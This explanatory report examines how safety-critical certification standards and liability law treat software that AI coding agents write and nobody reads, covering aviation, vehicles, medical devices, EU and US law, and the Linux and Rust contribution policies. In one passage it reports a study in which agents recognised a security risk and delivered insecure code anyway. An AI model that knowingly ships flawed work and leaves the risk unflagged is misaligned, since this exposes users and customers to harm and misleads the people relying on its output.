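Tool qualification is evidence that a tool is dependable enough for the job a team gives it. DO-178C determines when a tool needs it, and a companion document, DO-330, sets out how to provide it. A tool needs qualification only if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output in the usual way. There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. For Level A software, they would apply to a language model like this:

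| What the model does | What the team does | Qualification needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code | Carries out every required check | None |
| Writes code | Skips the code review | TQL-1 |
| Reviews code | Accepts its review instead of a person's | TQL-5 |
| Reviews code | Also drops a different check because of the result | TQL-4 |

Compilers are an example of the first row. Teams seldom qualify them, because the tests run on the compiled program and would expose many of a compiler's mistakes. At Level A, engineers must also account for any compiled instructions that don't trace back to the source code.

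The second row describes how unread code gets into certified aircraft. Code generators such as SCADE's turn precise diagrams into C by fixed rules. The generator's makers can write a requirement for each rule and test it, much as developers do for the aircraft's own software. Once a regulator accepts that evidence for a project, its engineers review the diagrams and don't have to review the C.

Language models are a poor fit for this process. ELISA points out in its slides that the models' results are probabilistic, and asks whether anyone can estimate how often the models will be wrong or explain how they reach an answer. It concludes that "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes.

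Nobody can define the set of requests for which a model always writes correct code, let alone show that it does. SCADE's fixed rules make both possible for its diagrams. The randomness of a model's output is probably a smaller problem. A human programmer wouldn't write identical code twice either, and the code stays the same once it is in a file. A team could make the output more repeatable by fixing the model's version and settings, but the model might then repeat the same mistake every time.

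Frequent updates make this worse, because qualification applies to a particular version of a tool used in a particular way. A team could run one frozen model on its own computers for the whole life of an aircraft programme, but it would miss all later improvements.

Qualifying a model as a reviewer looks easier, since TQL-5 requires much less evidence about how the tool works inside. The team still has to define which faults the tool will detect and show that it detects them. This is manageable for a static analyser that looks for one kind of fault, but it would be very hard for a model that replaces the whole code review, because AI reviewers still accept many faulty changes. The model needs no qualification if it only gives advice and a person still does the full review.

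Assurance therefore has to come from checking the output. EASA (2026) took the same position in a September paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific. It proposed that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", and that tools whose output people rely on without such checks should be qualified in proportion to the risk. The paper covers AI tools in general and doesn't single out coding agents.

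Full, independent verification by people would use up much of the time an agent saves, because people can't read code as fast as agents write it. If a team automates the checking instead, the checking tool may need qualification. The most promising candidate for such a tool is a small proof checker that applies fixed rules, and the model that wrote the code and proof wouldn't need qualification. People would still have to review the specification, and the finished program would need testing on the aircraft's hardware.

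### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. The level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Components below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management.

ISO 26262 gives engineers more choice of method than DO-178C does. For each safety level, it lists methods as recommended or highly recommended, and teams can substitute others if they can justify them. It highly recommends static analysis at every level, formal inspection of the code from ASIL B upwards, and MC/DC at ASIL D. The standard is voluntary, and carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so a car may go on sale without a regulator examining the code evidence.

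The rules for tools in ISO 26262 lead to much the same answer as in aviation. A carmaker first considers whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. If it could, the carmaker then judges how likely later checks are to catch the error. When that likelihood is high, the tool needs no qualification. A coding agent can introduce errors, so whether it needs qualification depends on the later checks, and a carmaker could hardly place high confidence in tests that the same agent wrote. A good record from past use can also count towards qualification, but only for the version that was used.

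### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has three safety classes, and here A is the least severe. Class C applies where a fault could lead to death or serious injury, and Class B where it could lead to less serious injury. For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must verify each software unit against its own acceptance criteria. The standard doesn't specify MC/DC or any other coverage measure.

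IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has a category called software of unknown provenance (SOUP). This covers general-purpose software that the manufacturer didn't develop for the device, and older software without adequate development records. Code that an agent writes for a particular device doesn't fit the first description. Calling it SOUP wouldn't help much, because for Classes B and C the manufacturer has to state what the component must do and study its published list of known faults, and newly generated code has no such list.

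The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises IEC 62304, but its 2023 guidance uses a separate scale with two levels, Basic and Enhanced, to decide how much documentation a manufacturer should submit. If a software fault could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, the Enhanced level applies, and the manufacturer should also submit a detailed software design and unit test results.

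The FDA judges this risk before considering any protective measures, while IEC 62304 takes protection outside the software into account. If an app controls an insulin pump, a separate mechanical limit on each dose can put the app in a lower IEC 62304 class, but the FDA would still expect Enhanced documentation.

Neither level of documentation includes the source code, so a submission could look complete even if nobody had read the code. But the manufacturer would still need evidence that the software was fit for its purpose. The FDA's older guidance on software validation warns that testing alone is usually not enough to establish this.

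### AI that writes the software and AI inside the product

Most recent rules on AI in these industries cover AI that runs inside the product, such as a trained neural network that spots other aircraft, rather than AI that writes the product's code. The network's behaviour comes from training data, so engineers can't trace it from a requirement to a line of code, and EASA also asks for evidence about the data and the training. When a language model writes the thrust-reverser rule, the model isn't on the aircraft, and the result is an ordinary line of code that engineers can trace and test in the usual way.

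EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 (NPA 2025-07) mainly concern AI inside products and operations. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying it will at first limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Those limits wouldn't by themselves stop an agent from writing Level A code that engineers then check. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, an EASA manager expected that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified in early 2026. That certification would set a precedent for AI inside an aircraft, but not for unread code.

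The proposal may also affect tools that check software. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a site about drone rules, lists AI verification tools without independent human checks among the proposal's exclusions. If that summary is accurate, a manufacturer couldn't use the new rules to get an unsupervised AI reviewer accepted. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show that EASA treats work on AI tools as separate from this proposal.

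More specific standards are being developed. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) reports that a draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and that ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI, is expected by the end of 2026.

The FAA doesn't appear to have published a position on AI-written airborne code. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is about developing ways to assure AI technology and using AI to improve safety. The agency's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only its own employees and contractors, and an August policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) is also about internal use.

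The FDA doesn't seem to have a specific position on AI-written device code either. Its best-known recent policy on AI lets a manufacturer get certain changes to an AI-enabled device authorised in advance. The manufacturer has to describe the changes, how it will test them and what effects they could have. A coding agent free to rewrite any part of the software wouldn't fit this policy, because nobody could describe its changes beforehand.

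There also seems to be no public record of a regulator certifying safety-critical code that a language model wrote and nobody read. Manufacturers rarely publish their certification evidence, so some certified products may well contain AI-written code that engineers checked in full. Most of the published work is research. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025), for example, proposes a framework that gives a model structured specifications for safety-critical vehicle software. To test whether code from such a project could be certified, a manufacturer would have to submit the code for a real product, with evidence for every objective that code review normally supports.

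## Who answers for code that nobody read?

The firm that ships an application is usually liable to the customers it harms, whether or not anyone there has read the code. It can try to recover what it pays from the companies whose tools wrote the code, but its contracts with them usually leave it with most of the cost.

### One leak, five possible defendants

Suppose a four-person firm sells a phone app that reminds people to take their medicines. One employee built it by prompting an agent on an app-building platform, which also hosts the app's database. Nobody read the code. The agent never wrote the database rules that limit each customer to their own records, a flaw Palmer also found in sites built with Lovable. A stranger downloads every customer's name, phone number and list of medicines.

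| Party | Why it might be liable | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | Released the app without checking who could read the data | An employer normally answers for mistakes its employees make at work |
| The firm | Sold the app and collected the data | Very little |
| The platform | Hosts the database and didn't block an unsafe setting | Its terms may make customers responsible for security |
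| The model developer | Its model left out a well-known protection | It had no dealings with the firm's customers and didn't release the app |
| Open-source authors | The app uses their libraries | They gave the code away without promises, and this flaw wasn't in it |

In the EU and the UK, customers would probably start with data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept a version of after leaving the EU, puts the main duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, in this case the firm. The firm must secure the data in proportion to the risk, tell the regulator within 72 hours about any breach that puts people at risk, and compensate people harmed by its violations.

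In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar leak, in which hackers took data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its security was adequate. That is hard to prove for a firm that has neither read its code nor tested who can reach the data.

The firm can't pass the blame to the software either. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline had to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

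### What the contracts say

Deng and colleagues observe that many coding agents leave the user responsible for design quality, security review, deployment and maintenance. Lovable relied on the same division of responsibility when it disputed the CVE entry about its customers' open databases.

Up to 2025, OpenAI's general terms of use required users to check the model's output, with human review where appropriate, before using it. They also capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Under such a cap, a firm that paid $300 for a year's access and lost $80,000 in a leak could recover at most $300. Business contracts and local law may change this result. Terms also change often, so a firm should keep a copy of the version it accepted.

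These terms bind only the people who agreed to them. The app's customers have no contract with the model developer, so the cap doesn't limit their claims. But they need a legal ground other than contract, usually negligence or product liability.

### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence case, a customer has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm that the law compensates. Strict product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused a covered kind of harm. Strict liability therefore depends on the defect and the harm it caused, whether or not the firm read the code.

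Failure to review the code matters most in negligence, where it can be evidence of carelessness. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test, under which a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

```
B < P * L

B = cost of the precaution
P = probability of the harm without it
L = size of the loss
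```

Suppose the app has a 5% chance of a leak that would cost customers €100,000, so the expected loss is €5,000. Testing the database rules might cost €400 and remove nearly all of that risk. Having a specialist read the whole app might cost €8,000, more than the expected loss. By this standard, the firm may have been careless in not testing the rules, but not in leaving most of the code unread. Most courts weigh these factors without doing the arithmetic.

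The failure to review must also have caused the harm. Many of the flaws Deng and colleagues found were protections that had been left out, and an inexperienced reader would probably overlook their absence. If the employee would have missed the absent rules even if she had read the code, her failure to read it didn't cause the leak. A customer would do better to argue that the firm should have run a test or hired somebody competent.

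An agent's records could settle such arguments. In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, agents sometimes recognised a risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. If the firm's session log contains a warning that the database is open to anyone, it will be hard to claim that nobody could have known.

### The EU's new product liability directive

Directive 2024/2853 brings software clearly within the EU's strict liability rules, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products. However, a substantially modified product can count as new, so an app from 2025 could come under the new rules if an agent rewrites it in 2027.

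Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. For the medicine app, the results would be roughly these:

| What the app does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Tells a customer to take a double dose, which makes her ill | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deletes a customer's family photos | Yes, as destruction of personal data, if she suffers a loss |
| Deletes a pharmacist's business records | No, because he uses the data professionally |
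| Stops working | No, because the only damage is to the product itself |
| Leaks a customer's list of medicines | Not by itself, but it covers medically recognised psychological harm from the leak |

Most victims of this leak would therefore get no compensation under the directive. Its preamble lists privacy infringements among the harms that don't trigger liability on their own, so those customers would have to rely on data protection law.

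Where the directive does apply, a firm that sells an app under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if a platform designed the app for it. The firm can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. It has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anybody to discover the defect. That standard is objective, so the firm can't rely on never having looked for the defect.

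The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity. But if the firm builds such a library into its app, the firm is liable for the library's defects.

It is less clear whether the directive covers the platform and the model developer. A hosted database that the app can't work without can count as a component, and the supplier of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer. A model that only wrote the code isn't part of the finished app, so a court would have to decide whether its developer is liable.

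The rules on evidence may matter as much as the rules on liability. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can require the firm to present this evidence in an easily understood form. A firm that never understood its own code might have to pay an expert to explain it. If the firm doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

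### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets out what manufacturers must do before and after they sell software. It covers products that connect to a device or network, including the medicine app and the remote services the app depends on. It generally doesn't cover ordinary websites that aren't part of such a product, so it won't apply to many vibe-coded web applications.

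The text adopted in 2024 sets these dates:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties |

The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. The firm must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for firms to file incident reports under several EU laws.

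From December 2027, the firm must also assess the app's security risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and make it secure by default. The firm must check the components it builds in, keep a list of at least the main ones, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. For most products, the manufacturer can assess compliance itself. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

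The act doesn't require anyone to read the code, but complying with it is harder if nobody has. An employee who can't explain the app will struggle to write the risk assessment, and an agent that adds libraries unprompted can quickly make the list of components out of date. The act doesn't itself compensate customers, but a breach of it could help them claim compensation under the product liability directive, which presumes a defect if a product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm they suffered.

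### The United States and the United Kingdom

Neither country has a direct equivalent of the new EU rules. American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. The ruling was preliminary and concerned the app's design, and the parties later settled.

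Negligence claims over leaked data can succeed in some states. In 2018, Pennsylvania's highest court held that the hospital group UPMC had a duty to take reasonable care of employee data stored on its internet-connected computers. In federal courts, claimants must show concrete harm, which can be hard when nobody has yet misused their data. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against firms whose security is unreasonably poor. A federal appeals court upheld that power in 2015, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham.

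In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods, but it is doubtful whether software supplied on its own counts as goods. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025. Negligence is also a weak basis for a claim over a data leak. In 2021, the High Court struck out a negligence claim that a customer brought against the retailer DSG after a cyberattack, reasoning that data protection law already covered the retailer's duties. In 2025, the Court of Appeal held that data protection claimants don't have to show that their harm was serious, though any fear that their data will be misused must be well founded.

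None of these cases involved unread AI-written code, but they suggest that a court would look at what the firm did to protect its customers, and would consider its choice of tool mainly as part of that question.

### Projects that require a person to answer

Open-source projects can't wait for the courts, because they have to accept or reject contributions every day. The Linux kernel's official documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line to a change. A contributor uses that line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Only a person can certify this, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

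The kernel project also used to ask contributors to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag. Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that maintainers agreed at their annual summit on 8 October 2026 to drop the tag. Only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle carried it, about 10%, but one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors were using language models. Some contributors didn't know the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash.

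Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the tag on the Linux kernel mailing list in July, saying it was already useful for many changes in his areas. By October he supported its removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, objected that a rule sets out the project's expectations even if some people ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that the choice of tool was irrelevant: "I expect people to understand what they are doing."

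What counts as understanding is less clear. Linuxstans reports that Torvalds recently used a model to understand a bug in code he found too obscure to follow. A test confirmed the bug and found three more from 2013. He had good evidence that the bugs were real, but his understanding of the code came partly from a model.

The Rust programming language took the opposite course on disclosure. Five of its teams adopted the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* for the main repository, which holds the compiler and standard library. Michels and colleagues describe Rust as having banned "vibecoded" contributions, but the adopted policy is narrower. It allows code that a model created if:

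- a reviewer has agreed in advance to look at it;
- it is very unlikely to undermine Rust's safety guarantees, a limit that doesn't bind the project's own members;
- it meets at least the usual standard of quality and has thorough tests;
- the author and the reviewer both commit to understanding it fully;
- the author discloses that a model created it.

The policy says the project doesn't want "vibe-coded" pull requests that degrade the codebase, and that contributors "cannot place any blame on an LLM". An AI review can't replace a human one. If more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week window are model-created, the project stops accepting them for at least ten days.

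Rust's teams know that they can't enforce many of these clauses. They want to remove plausible deniability, so that anyone who hides a model's involvement has to lie. Lying can lead to a warning and eventually a ban. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, adds that reviewers mostly have to decide whether a change is a good idea, and that they need an author who understands the change and can plan for its future. The main repository had 1,281 open pull requests at the time.

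Linux and Rust agree that a person must understand and answer for each change. They disagree about whether an unreliable disclosure rule is better than none. Rust has a stronger reason to keep one, because its reviewers can refuse to look at model-created code and need to know which code that is.

### What provenance records can prove

A provenance record documents where a piece of software came from. Such records can help establish who is responsible, but each kind proves less than it may seem to.

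| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off line | Somebody using that name certified the right to submit the code | That they read it |
| AI disclosure tag | The contributor declared that a model helped | That untagged code is human-written |
| Signed commit | Somebody with the right key signed exactly this version | Whether a person or an agent was using the key |
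| Signed build record | A particular service built this file from that source code | That the source code is safe |
| Review approval | An account approved this version at a certain time | How closely anyone read it |

The signed records are the hardest to fake. They rely on a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so a firm can show that the version it tested is the one it shipped. But a signed build record for the Claude Code release that leaked Anthropic's source code would have been genuine, because the official build process produced the faulty package.

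Records of AI use depend on honesty and on everyone keeping them. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted that at least one kernel maintainer was removing the Assisted-by tags before accepting changes. His proposed change would also make the tag less detailed. The tag originally named the model, but developers later reduced it to "LLM" because they thought the names gave software companies free advertising. As a result, the tag could not be used to trace every change by a model that later turned out to be faulty.

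Nobody can reliably tell by inspecting code whether AI wrote it. The game engine project Bevy banned all AI-generated contributions, then found that it couldn't enforce the ban fairly or reliably.

A firm that wants to show it took care should record what a person checked, such as "tested that one customer can't see another's medicines", along with a hash of the version tested. In court, that record would be much more useful than a label marking the code as AI-assisted.

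### Who can own AI-written code?

Copyright law determines whether anyone can own the code and license it to others. In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to count as the author, though copyright can protect a person's own edits and arrangement of the material. For works without a human author, UK law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author, but the government has consulted on abolishing this rule.

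A model provider may transfer its rights in the output to the user, but it can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. If nobody holds copyright in the medicine app's code, the firm may be unable to stop a competitor from copying it. The firm may also be unable to enforce an open-source licence on the code, because the licence's conditions depend on copyright.

The code may also belong to somebody else, because a model can reproduce code from its training data. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reported in 2025 that many kernel developers feared ownership claims over such code and expected them to take years of litigation to resolve. The sign-off rule leaves this risk with contributors, who certify that they have the right to submit the code even though they may have no way to check its origin.

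### Should whoever ships the code answer for all of it?

The case for holding a firm fully responsible for the software it ships is that the firm decides when that software is ready to use. It also knows what data it collects and who should see it, while a general-purpose model may not distinguish a confidential list of medicines from a public list of opening hours. If firms could blame the model, they would have less reason to test their software, and customers would have to work out which supplier was at fault before they could claim compensation.

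Deng and colleagues object that this holds people responsible for design and code they may be unable to judge, since the agent does most of both. They want toolmakers to build common security rules into their agents and check for exposed secrets and default passwords before release. They also advise users to treat generated applications as prototypes and not expose them casually to real users.

British officials have also placed part of the burden on people with security expertise. In March 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre warned about the risks of vibe coding, according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*. The same day, its chief executive, Richard Horne, called for rapid development of safeguards so that code-generation tools become "a net positive for security", Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports. These statements create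 no legal duty, but a customer suing for negligence could cite them as evidence that the risk was well known.

Deng and colleagues have the stronger argument about prevention. A platform that refused to publish an app with an open database could prevent many leaks with one change. Otherwise, each of its customers would have to learn about a setting they may never have heard of. The Linux and Rust rules don't weaken this argument, because those projects can reject a contributor who doesn't understand the code, while nobody screens a small firm's app in the same way before its customers use it.

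Even if the duty to prevent flaws shifts, the firm could remain liable to its customers, who need one obvious party to claim against. It could then have a right to recover part of the cost from a platform that shipped an unsafe default, which would give both of them a reason to test. Letting customers claim against the platform directly would also help when the firm can't pay. A four-person firm may go bankrupt after a serious leak, and its liability is then worth little to the people whose medication details are on the internet. Contracts like OpenAI's work against this arrangement, because a firm that can recover only $300 can do little to make its suppliers pay for unsafe tools.
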